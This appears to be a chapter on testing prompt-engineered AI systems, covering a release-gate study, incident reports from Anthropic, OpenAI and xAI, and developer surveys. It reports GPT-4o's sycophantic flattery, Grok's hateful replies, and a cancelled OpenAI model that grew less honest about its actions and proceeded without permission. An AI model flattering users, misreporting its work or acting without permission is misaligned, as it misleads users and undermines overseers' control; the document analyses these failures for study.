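| Safety tests passed | at least 95% | 96% to 100% |
| Answers that cite evidence where they should | at least 80% | 50% to 100% |

The gate promotes a version that meets all five requirements. It rejects one that falls below 70% of any required score and holds anything in between for a person to examine. It promoted 36 versions, rejected two and held none. Both rejections came in the first two runs, when only half of the relevant answers cited evidence.

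The citation check was therefore the only one that ever affected a decision. Maiorano tested its value by removing it, and found that the gate would then have promoted both "severe" failures. But those two versions counted as severe because the full gate had rejected them, so the result can't show that the gate's decisions were right. The limits are also loose. Over the 38 runs the assistant completed 97.9% of tasks on average, so a typical version could lose 17 percentage points and still be promoted. The test set grew from 59 to 133 questions during the study, which makes it hard to tell whether a lower score meant a worse assistant or harder questions.

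Two people and an LLM judge also graded 60 test conversations without seeing the gate's verdicts. Maiorano reports how often they agreed with the gate, and for the two people the underlying counts follow from those figures:

| Grader | Rejected, of 20 that the gate failed | Rejected, of 40 that the gate passed |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 6 | 6 |
| Second person | 2 | 4 |
| LLM judge | 7 | 9 |

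The second person rejected a tenth of each group, as we would expect if the gate's verdict were unrelated to the quality of the reply. This is weaker evidence against the gate than it seems, because 16 of its 20 failures were replies that took too long, which a reader can't see in the text. It is more worrying that people rejected 10% to 15% of the conversations the gate passed, and the faults the judge found in them included cut-off replies and invented product features. The gate's average completion rate of 97.9% therefore probably overstates how often the assistant gave an acceptable answer.

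A gate like this can establish that a version met fixed limits on a known list of questions, but only if its checks are correct, so the checks need testing too. The pseudocode published with the study counts a low response time as a failure, just like a low score, so it would reject any version that met the 15-second limit. The real gate evidently worked differently, since it promoted 36 versions. This part of a gate is ordinary code, and one unit test would catch the mistake.

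## Incident reports from deployed systems

Maiorano's gate tested an assistant that hadn't launched. When a fault reaches customers, the company sometimes publishes a post-mortem explaining what went wrong and how engineers fixed it. The most detailed post-mortems come from AI companies, which have far larger testing budgets than a kitchenware shop.

### A word limit in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, alternates between writing short passages and calling tools, for example to read a file or run a test. In spring 2026 Anthropic was preparing it for a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length. The developers therefore added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail".

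Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions in the evaluations the company ran. The instruction shipped with Opus 4.7 on April 16. Anthropic was already investigating complaints about Claude Code, and its engineers removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each (ablation), using a broader set of evaluations than before the release. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

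The broader evaluations probably mattered more than the ablation, because the original set had shown no harm from the new line. Anthropic doesn't say how many cases the evaluation contained, or whether the 3% fall is relative or in percentage points. If it means three points, a small test set could easily have missed it, since detecting a fall from 90% to 87% takes about 1,800 trials of each version. The figure may also be somewhat inflated, because it comes from the one evaluation that showed a drop. But the drop appeared in two models, so chance is a less likely explanation, and removing one line took so little effort that Anthropic didn't need to be certain.

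Anthropic had noted that Opus 4.7's long-windedness made it better at hard problems. One plausible reason is that a model works from its own earlier text. A limit of 25 words between tool calls leaves little room to record what a file contained or why a repair failed. The exception for tasks that need more detail applied only to final responses.

Ablation can miss lines that matter. If two lines of a prompt both ask for short answers, removing either one changes little because the other still applies, so neither appears to matter. Anthropic says the word limit caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so interactions between lines are a practical concern. Testing every pair of lines would catch many of these interactions, but a 100-line prompt has 4,950 pairs. Even removing 100 lines one at a time would produce a few false alarms.

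InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports a user's claim that the instructions to be brief were still in the prompt after their announced removal. The user wrote a script to counteract five bad habits and got better results, which InfoQ takes as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. This support is weak because the script changed several things at once and the user had no controlled comparison.

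### Two other faults in the same report

Anthropic traced the complaints to three separate changes, and only the last was an edit to the system prompt:

| Change | In effect (2026) | What testing showed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Slightly worse results, much shorter waits |
| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions | March 26 to April 10 | No fault |
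| Word limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | No regressions |

Reasoning effort controls how much the model thinks before it acts. Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because long periods of thinking could make the program appear frozen. Its tests had detected the loss of quality, but the company misjudged what users wanted. Most users stayed on medium even after Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but enough complained that the company reversed the decision. Counting the users who kept the default would therefore have overstated how popular the change was.

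The second fault was a bug in ordinary code. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. To make it cheaper to resume an old session, engineers wrote code to clear most of this reasoning once, after an hour without activity, but the code cleared it again on every later turn. The model kept working with less and less of that record, and users noticed that it forgot things and repeated itself.

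This bug got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Engineers took over a week to find the cause. Conventional testing can also miss a fault, even one that is exactly defined.

Once engineers had found the bug, though, a regression test could target the faulty operation by resuming an idle session, sending three messages and checking that the deletion ran only once. The word limit can't be tested this way, because the evidence against it is a difference between two scores. Reading code can also reveal a bug. Opus 4.7 found this one when Anthropic later gave it the faulty change and the surrounding code, although Opus 4.6 did not.

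The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like one broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Some outside evidence supports the users. InfoQ describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, in which Claude shifted from researching a problem before editing to editing first. Her data can't show how much each change contributed, though the word limit does not explain complaints that began in March.

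Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to continue the ablations. It will gradually roll out changes that might reduce quality. More staff will also use the public version, because many had been using a different build from customers.

### Prompt changes that OpenAI cleared

When users complain about a prompt-engineered system, the prompt is not always the cause. In autumn 2025, users reported that Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, had become worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a week-long investigation in which a team tested possible causes one by one. The team ran evaluations on two months of prompt changes and concluded that none had contributed to a regression. They also found that the software had begun adding two extra line breaks around the description of the model's tools, but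 concluded that this did not affect performance.

The investigation found several smaller problems instead. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. Codex summarises a long conversation when it fills the context window, and its performance fell with each summary. A bug in the code that restricts which tokens the model can choose sometimes made the model switch languages mid-sentence, but this affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Users were also connecting Codex to more external tools, so some of the perceived decline may have come from harder conditions.

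This is one of the few public reports of prompt edits that engineers tested and found harmless. Tibo doesn't state how small an effect the evaluations could detect, so it is unclear how reassuring the result is. Anthropic's first evaluations also found no harm from the word limit.

### GPT-4o and users' approval

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The fault began in training, not in a prompt. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

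According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains such updates by having the model write replies, scoring them with several reward signals, and making high-scoring replies more likely. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down often identifies a bad answer, but users also tend to prefer replies that agree with them. This signal and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

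An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The total reward is a weighted average of the two signals:

| Weight on approval | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

If two changes each add 0.06 to the weight on approval, the honest reply still scores higher after either change alone, but the flattering reply scores higher after both, and training starts to favour it.

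OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed test sets, and its A/B tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, a small group of users tries the new version, and the company compares their ratings and usage with those for the old one. But those ratings include the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes that had become part of the reward. In the example, the flattering reply would win a test based on approval by 0.9 to 0.6, whatever the weights. OpenAI had trained the model partly on a proxy and then checked it with much the same proxy, so the A/B tests were unlikely to expose the fault.

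OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published statement of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the evaluations the company used to decide whether to release an update measured it.

Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released it anyway because the users in the A/B test seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision. The warning looks more decisive in hindsight than it could have at the time. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out well. If they often do, blocking every update that feels slightly off would also block many good ones.

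The release reached all users on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. Late that night it changed ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. The prompt edit served as a stopgap because OpenAI could make it sooner than it could safely replace the model, although OpenAI gives no measurement of how well the edit worked. The urgency also left no time for the weeks of testing that Anthropic gave its word limit.

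OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It planned to use both training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. It later added sycophancy to its release evaluations and said concerns about behaviour could block a launch even when the metrics looked good.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's models also developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. Like GPT-4o's flattery, the habit began in training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces it to a reward for the "Nerdy" personality, one of several styles that ChatGPT users could choose.

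OpenAI first measured the habit after it released GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in a check of the model's verbal habits. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI doesn't give the baseline rates, and it wasn't especially alarmed by the increases.

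After another increase with GPT-5.4, OpenAI found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Per response, that is about 78 times the rate elsewhere:

(66.7/2.5) / (33.3/97.5) ≈ 78

The personality's system prompt, which called for playful language, explains part of the difference. Users who choose a nerdy assistant may also talk about fantasy more often. OpenAI therefore tested the training reward directly by comparing its scores for outputs on the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to be higher for outputs with the creature words. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it examined, but 21 is the smallest number that gives that percentage. If the creature words had no systematic effect on the reward, outputs containing them would tend to score higher in 16 or more of 21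 independent datasets only about 1% of the time.

OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but during training the model's mentions of goblins and gremlins grew by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. The company also found many examples containing these words in the data it used to train GPT-5.5. It describes a loop in which a reward encourages a phrase, the model uses it more often, and some of the model's outputs become training data that reinforces the phrase. Retiring the Nerdy personality in March 2026 reduced the mentions in GPT-5.4's outputs, but GPT-5.5, which never had that personality, used the words more than GPT-5.4 did.

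OpenAI doesn't name any release check that failed because of the goblins, and an ordinary evaluation set would probably have missed them. Suppose one reply in 10,000 mentioned a goblin before the change. A 175% increase would raise this to 2.75 in 10,000, and a set of 200 replies would have only about a 5% chance of including a goblin. Ordinary code can find a given word in millions of conversations, so the hard part was thinking to look for goblins.

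To fix the fault, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so it still had the habit when employees tried it in Codex. They added an instruction to the developer's prompt, where it appeared twice. *The Goblin Incident* (Vaughan, 2026) quotes its ban on goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

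The instruction suppresses the habit without removing its cause. OpenAI published a command that lets users run Codex without the instruction. The company reports no comparison of GPT-5.5 with and without it, so we don't know how much it helped or whether it affected anything else. Telling the model not to mention pigeons is unlikely to harm much code, but the word limit in Claude Code had also looked harmless.

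### Grok's instructions

Prompts played a more direct part in two failures of Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X. In May 2025 it brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. IT-Online quotes xAI's explanation that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the prompt on May 14, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the person responsible avoided the review process. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. Better evaluations wouldn't have helped, since nobody ran any on the new prompt. xAI promised stricter review of prompt edits, a 24-hour monitoring team and public copies of the prompts.

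In July, Grok posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. xAI published a technical explanation, which the web page *groks instructies* reproduces. The company says that before a release it tests the underlying model and then the complete bot, including how its system prompt handles the kinds of people who use X. But at about 11 p.m. on July 7, an update to code that runs before the bot caused the software to append a set of old instructions. xAI doesn't say whether that update went through the same tests.

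Staff noticed the bad replies the next morning and disabled the bot that afternoon, about 16 hours after the update. They used ablations to identify three lines as the main causes. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another was an instruction to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third was to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to match hateful posts earlier in a thread instead of refusing to join in. Reflecting the tone of a post can work well in a friendly conversation, so a test set without hostile threads might have missed the problem.

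xAI deleted the old instructions, reran the bot on simulations of the threads that had triggered the replies, and added monitoring. Part of this failure would also have been easy to catch with conventional software. The harness could compare the instructions it is about to send with the version that people reviewed:

```python
assert instructions_sent == instructions_reviewed
```

This check has an exact oracle and needs no model. It ensures that earlier tests apply to the prompt in use, though it can't show that the reviewed instructions are good. Publishing the prompt doesn't provide the same protection if other code can add text afterwards.

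The appended lines may not have been the whole cause. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, found that xAI had edited Grok's public instructions a few days earlier to tell it not to avoid politically incorrect claims, an edit that xAI's technical explanation doesn't discuss. xAI also described the cause as independent of the underlying model. But its owner, Elon Musk, blamed "garbage" in the foundation model and wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok's behaviour with the system prompt, in a post included in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. The two accounts can both be partly right. Removing a line from the prompt can show that this model stops misbehaving without it, but a different model might have followed the same line harmlessly.

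A week after the incident, xAI described two further faults in its new model, Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, it searched the internet and found a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion, it searched for what xAI or Musk had said. Willison (2025) records that xAI responded by editing the prompt again, telling Grok to rely on its own analysis. The surname fault shows how a deployed system's inputs can change after testing, because the meme Grok found came from publicity about the earlier failure.

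### Names in ChatGPT

In a milder incident, some users complained in September 2026 that ChatGPT began nearly every reply with their name. After OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in late November, others complained that it never used their names. *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name* (Keverenge, 2026) quotes Justin Bleuel, an OpenAI employee, who said that the company had asked the previous model to use names less often and had "overcorrected". OpenAI was releasing a fix by December 8.

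Neither Bleuel's statement nor the article explains which checks the change had passed. It is also unclear whether OpenAI made the request in a prompt or through training. ChatGPT told some users that it had instructions to avoid their names, which suggests a prompt, but a model's description of its own instructions can be wrong. If OpenAI carried an instruction over from one model to the next, the incident would support Anthropic's new practice of using model-specific instructions only with the model they were written for.

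"Less often" also sets no lower limit. A check that only counted excessive use of names would have given a perfect score to a model that never used them. A better property test would require the share of conversations containing the user's name to stay within a range, which somebody would have to choose.

### What company reports can show

One well-documented incident is enough to prove that a type of failure can happen. The Claude Code report shows that a one-line edit can pass weeks of testing and still lower a score the company cares about. The shop can't use the report to estimate how likely its own next edit is to do the same, because Anthropic doesn't say how many other edits it made or how many went well.

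Post-mortems also give a distorted picture of testing, because they mostly cover faults that the tests missed. Suppose a company makes 50 harmful prompt edits. Its tests catch 45, the other five reach customers, and the company writes about the two that users notice. Both reports will describe a fault that passed every check, although the tests caught 90% of the harmful edits. The public record could look the same if the tests had caught only five and the company had written about two of the other 45.

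Failures caught before release seldom become public. One exception is OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had become less honest about what it had done and more likely to proceed without permission. After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI had promised to let problems such as deception block a launch. The cancellation is consistent with that promise, but it concerns a model and provides little evidence of how well companies screen their prompts.

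Companies also publish successes, but these are no more representative. Upsun, a software company, reports in *Prompts are the new legacy code* that it cut its code-review agent's system prompt by about 80% and removed four supporting agents. Quality didn't change, reviews took about 25% less time and the cost more than halved. Upsun sells the product, so it would have had less reason to publish a failed attempt.

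A company also decides when to disclose a failure and which cause to emphasise. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* covers an incident in which OpenAI's agents filled a German wiki. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks without disclosing it. The EU code of practice that OpenAI had signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the incident didn't clearly fit either category. On September 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary system for disclosing unexpected model behaviour, along with the first six reports. Regular reports should make the record less dependent on scandals, but OpenAI still chooses what to include.

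Faults that nobody notices don't appear in these reports. OpenAI now looks for some of them by having LLM judges read past conversations in which the user's mood got worse. On its alignment blog, OpenAI says it uses mood only to decide where to look and doesn't train models to improve users' mood. This search could find an assistant that frustrates people, but it is less suited to finding flattery like GPT-4o's, because many users enjoy being flattered.

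## Surveys of developers and studies of their code

Surveys and interviews cover teams that never write post-mortems, though they rely on people's accounts of their own work. Public code repositories show which tests developers wrote, but not what they checked by hand or in private.

### How teams check deployed agents

Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners. They began with teams in their own professional network and distributed the survey through events and a course at Berkeley, a meetup and social media. Their main results cover the 86 respondents whose systems were in production or in a pilot. Every question was optional, so the headline figures have different denominators:

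| Finding | Share | Count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses an off-the-shelf model without further training | 70% | 14 of 20 | Interviews |
| Takes at most about ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 41 of 60 | Survey |
| Relies on people to evaluate outputs | 74% | 23 of 31 | Survey |

The survey counts were calculated from the published percentages. Even if the 31 respondents were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the last figure would be about 59% to 90%.

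The survey shows that human evaluation is common among these teams, but not that they depend on it "primarily", as Pan and colleagues write, because respondents could select several methods. Of these teams, 52% used LLM judges and 42% used rule-based checks. The interviews are better evidence of how teams combine human review with LLM judges. Every interviewed team that used an LLM judge also had people review outputs, and some sent experts the replies that the judge rated with low confidence, plus a random sample of the rest. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of tasks with expected outputs and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring.

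### Limiting what an agent can do

A team that can't establish how often its agent fails can still limit the damage when it does. In one of the case studies, an agent that investigates outages can only read the production systems and write reports for engineers. Another prepares requests for insurance approval by looking up the patient's coverage, checking whether the treatment is medically necessary and identifying risks, always in that order. Sixteen of the 20 teams used such predefined workflows.

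This works as a substitute for testing because the damage depends on both the failure rate and the cost of each failure. Suppose the refund assistant has passed 200 tests without a failure. Its failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.5%, which at 1,000 conversations a day means up to 15 failures a day. If the refund tool rejects anything above £50 unless an employee approves it, 15 wrong refunds cost at most £750. The shop doesn't need to know which messages cause the failures, and it can check the £50 limit with an ordinary unit test.

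Limiting the number of steps has a similar effect. If an agent has an independent 98% chance of getting each step right, it has an 82% chance of completing ten steps without an error, but only a 36% chance of completing fifty. A person who checks the work every ten steps can correct a mistake before the agent builds further on it. Short workflows also leave fewer cases to test. With five possible actions at each step, there are 125 three-step sequences and almost ten million ten-step sequences.

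However, an employee who approves proposed refunds never sees the requests that the system wrongly refused. Approval also takes time, and people may stop reading carefully when nearly every proposal is fine. The shop can at least record employees' decisions and use them as a regression test, by checking whether the share of proposed refunds they reject rises, for example from 5% in May to 12% in June.

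Restrictions are common in open-source projects too. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined the May 2026 versions of 157 agent projects, each with at least 100 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub. In 148 of them, the agent could run commands on the host computer. Of these, 137 had some form of approval or authorisation, and 103 could isolate the agent's actions from the rest of the machine. The researchers recorded only whether a control existed, and warn that projects often protect one route to an action and leave another open.

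Neither study shows that restrictions make agents succeed. Pan and colleagues selected deployed systems, so they can't compare these with restricted agents that failed. Their interviewees also set step limits for other reasons, including speed. The data are from 2025, so teams may have allowed their agents more steps since then.

### Results that don't lead to a fix

Teams can also collect plenty of evaluation results without learning what to change. In early 2025, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who work on products built with language models, and 17 of them had trouble turning results into improvements (*Results-Actionability Gap*, 2026). The interviewers recruited researchers, designers, software engineers, data scientists and marketing staff through professional networks, social media and conferences. Most participants used existing models instead of training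 their own.

Some feedback was too general to act on. One tester found a chatbot patronising, which its developers hadn't noticed. They accepted the criticism but couldn't tell whether to change the tone, the persona, the length of the replies or the order of the conversation.

Precise scores were also hard to interpret, because a low score can have many causes. A product that answers questions from documents has a prompt, a model, a search component and settings for each. One interviewee described tracing a fault to a combination of six things. If six parts each have two versions, there are 64 combinations to compare, and detecting a small difference between two of those combinations can take over a thousand trials of each.

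Another team measured groundedness, the extent to which the source documents support an answer, but nobody could say what to do about an average score of 0.5. It could mean that half the answers had no support, perhaps because the search found the wrong documents, or that every answer mixed supported statements with invented ones, which would suggest a problem with the prompt or the model. Someone would have to read the answers to find out.

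Part of this problem is organisational. When the same interviewee asked whether the company would withdraw the product if the scores were bad, no one answered. Better measurement wouldn't settle that question, but the team could agree in advance which scores would block a release. Another interviewee lists the things that must not happen, turns each into a requirement and attaches tests to it. A failed test then shows which requirement was broken, although developers still have to find the cause.

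Twelve of the 19 interviewees relied on "vibe checks", trying the product informally and judging whether the output seemed right. One, who worked on a creative writing assistant, kept a huge spreadsheet of prompts and marked each on whether the characters sounded like real people. Van der Maden and colleagues argue that such judgement is a necessary adaptation to language models rather than a stopgap until better metrics exist. The EvalGen study partly supports this, since its participants discovered their criteria by reading outputs. But interviews can show only that these teams depend on judgement, not that nothing else would work. Eleven of the 19 described attempts to turn their informal checks into something reusable.

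The difficulty seems to persist even at well-funded companies. Van der Maden and colleagues cite an earlier study at Microsoft, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses, which found that only 36.3% of teams had proper evaluation mechanisms.

### Students testing their own applications

Beginners also test mostly by hand. In *Testing the Untestable*, Magalhaes, Santos and colleagues (2025) analysed 99 reports by third-year undergraduates who had built 21 applications in teams. Every application had to use a language model for a core feature. The course taught and graded ordinary software testing but gave no formal instruction in testing prompts.

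Students most often used exploratory testing, trying different inputs by hand with a goal in mind. Unplanned manual testing was the next most common method, and fewer teams wrote scripted or automated tests. Some students found automated tests unreliable because the replies varied, so they checked the format of a reply instead of its content.

The study doesn't give counts for each method. Several of the 99 reports describe the same project, so they amount to far fewer than 99 independent observations. Some of the evidence is also weaker than the summary suggests. The quotation chosen to illustrate prompt sensitivity comes from a student whose application recommended the same outfit whatever the prompt, which is closer to insensitivity. Students with a deadline and no users to lose are a poor guide to professional practice, but many professional teams in the interviews also started by trying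 things out.

### How developers change prompts

Studying repositories avoids the errors that arise when developers misremember their work or describe it too favourably. For *Prompting in the Wild*, Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024) collected 1,262 changed prompts from 243 fairly popular Python projects, up to August 2024. Many contained several edits, and the researchers sorted 1,463 edits by type.

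Prompts tended to grow, with developers adding a component, such as an instruction or an example, 440 times and removing one 129 times. Since models follow each instruction less reliably as the list gets longer, adding new ones could gradually weaken the older ones.

Another 441 edits, or 30%, only rephrased text, changed its formatting or corrected spelling and grammar. Developers presumably expected these edits to leave behaviour unchanged, but the brittleness experiments showed that such edits can alter results.

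Developers rarely explained their prompt changes in commit messages, the short notes that accompany changes to a repository. Of 931 messages, 204 (21.9%) mentioned the prompt, and most of those were as vague as "Update prompts". Only 62, about 7% of the total, described the change or its purpose. The study has no comparison with commit messages for ordinary code, which can also be vague, so it doesn't show that developers document prompts worse than code.

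Some edits contradicted the rest of the prompt. One edit added "Keep it short!" to a prompt that already specified chapters of "a meaningful length and not short". A language model flagged 205 possible contradictions, and two researchers confirmed 15 of them. Nobody reviewed the edits the model hadn't flagged, so there may have been more.

The researchers also tried to test whether documented changes had worked. Only seven of 101 projects had usable test cases or example inputs. Many of the others lacked tests for the code that called the model, and some prompts depended on databases or user input that the researchers couldn't reconstruct.

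### Tests in agent projects

Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, studied 39 agent frameworks and 439 applications that use them. They classified a sample of 377 tests from the frameworks and 382 from the applications. Tools and workflows accounted for over 70% of the testing effort, while prompts appeared in about 1% of tests. Four of the 382 application tests, also about 1%, were made with DeepEval, a tool that often uses LLM judges.

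These figures are shares of tests, not of projects. If a project has 999 small unit tests and one test that runs an evaluation set of 200 conversations, prompt tests make up 0.1% of the total. The researchers searched only files whose names begin with "test_", so they would have missed evaluations kept in other files or on a private service.

The results are less bleak when counted by project. Dai and colleagues found conventional tests in 137 of their 157 projects (87.3%) and some kind of evaluation, benchmark or simulated attack in 78 (49.7%). Only eight (5.1%) had tests for adversarial inputs such as prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. A project may also have an evaluation that nobody runs after editing a prompt, or that wouldn't catch a fault.

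Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, measured how thorough the tests were in ten popular open-source agents. They looked at the part of the harness that depends on the model's output, such as the code that reads a tool request. For the refund assistant, it could include this check, where the model supplies the requested amount:

```python
def amount_allowed(requested, price_paid):
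    return requested <= price_paid
```

Suppose a test requests £20 for a £50 pan. The test runs every line of the code, so line coverage is 100%. Mutation testing is stricter. A tool introduces small deliberate faults to create altered versions of the code, called mutants, and reruns the tests on each one. If the tool changes `<=` to `<`, the £20 test still passes and the mutant survives. A test that requests the full £50 would fail on the altered code and so "kill" the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill. It rarely reaches 100%, partly because some mutants behave exactly like the original code.

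| Agent | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | 92.8% | 83.1% | 70.9% |
| OpenClaw | 56.7% | 50.6% | 53.2% |
| Aider | 53.9% | 48.9% | 35.1% |
| RD-Agent | 5.4% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Average of all ten | 44.3% | 41.2% | 33.6% |

On average, the tests never ran the altered code for 38% of the mutants, and for another 26% they ran it but still passed. A developer could therefore introduce many bugs into the code that handles the model's replies without any test failing.

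Xiong and colleagues conclude that model-dependent code gets too little attention, but their figures don't show that developers neglect it more than other code. Average line coverage across whole projects was slightly higher than for this code, at 49.5%, but average branch coverage was lower, at 36.8%. These agents seem to be lightly tested overall.

### Difficulty, cost or habit

The tests in those ten agents usually replace the model with a prepared reply, so the code under test gives the same result every time and can be checked against an exact expected output. Randomness and the lack of a single right answer therefore can't explain that code's low coverage.

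Preparing realistic replies still takes work, because a reply may pass through several components that each expect certain data and a certain history. Kimi Code's developers wrote reusable helpers that produce valid model replies and tool calls, while OpenClaw's tests mostly build their own setups. Xiong and colleagues attribute much of the difference between the two to this. Their own test generator, designed for the same problem, found 122 bugs in the agents, 88 of them previously unknown. They have an interest in showing that existing tests are inadequate, but the agents' developers had confirmed 69 of the bugs. Better tools and more effort would therefore improve testing a good deal, at least for the harness.

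For the model's own behaviour, difficulty and cost are more plausible explanations. Two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed spent months collecting and labelling data for a test set. The team with the insurance agent learns about some mistakes only when a payment fails or a patient's approval is delayed. Coding agents are easier to check because developers can compile and run the code the agents write.

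Habit probably explains some of the rest. Writing one sentence about why a prompt changed takes little effort, but developers seldom did it. Anthropic has far more resources than most of these projects, yet it decided to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's prompt only after a faulty change had reached users.

Commercial teams may test more than open-source projects because they have paying customers, or less, because outsiders can't inspect their code. They may also keep their best test cases private, since these often contain customers' data. The commercial teams in the surveys and interviews volunteered, and people who are proud of their testing may be more willing to discuss it.

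Limited testing can also be a reasonable choice. If engineers read every report an agent writes before acting on it, a mistake may waste only a few minutes of their time. But the team would need much better tests before letting the agent make the changes itself.
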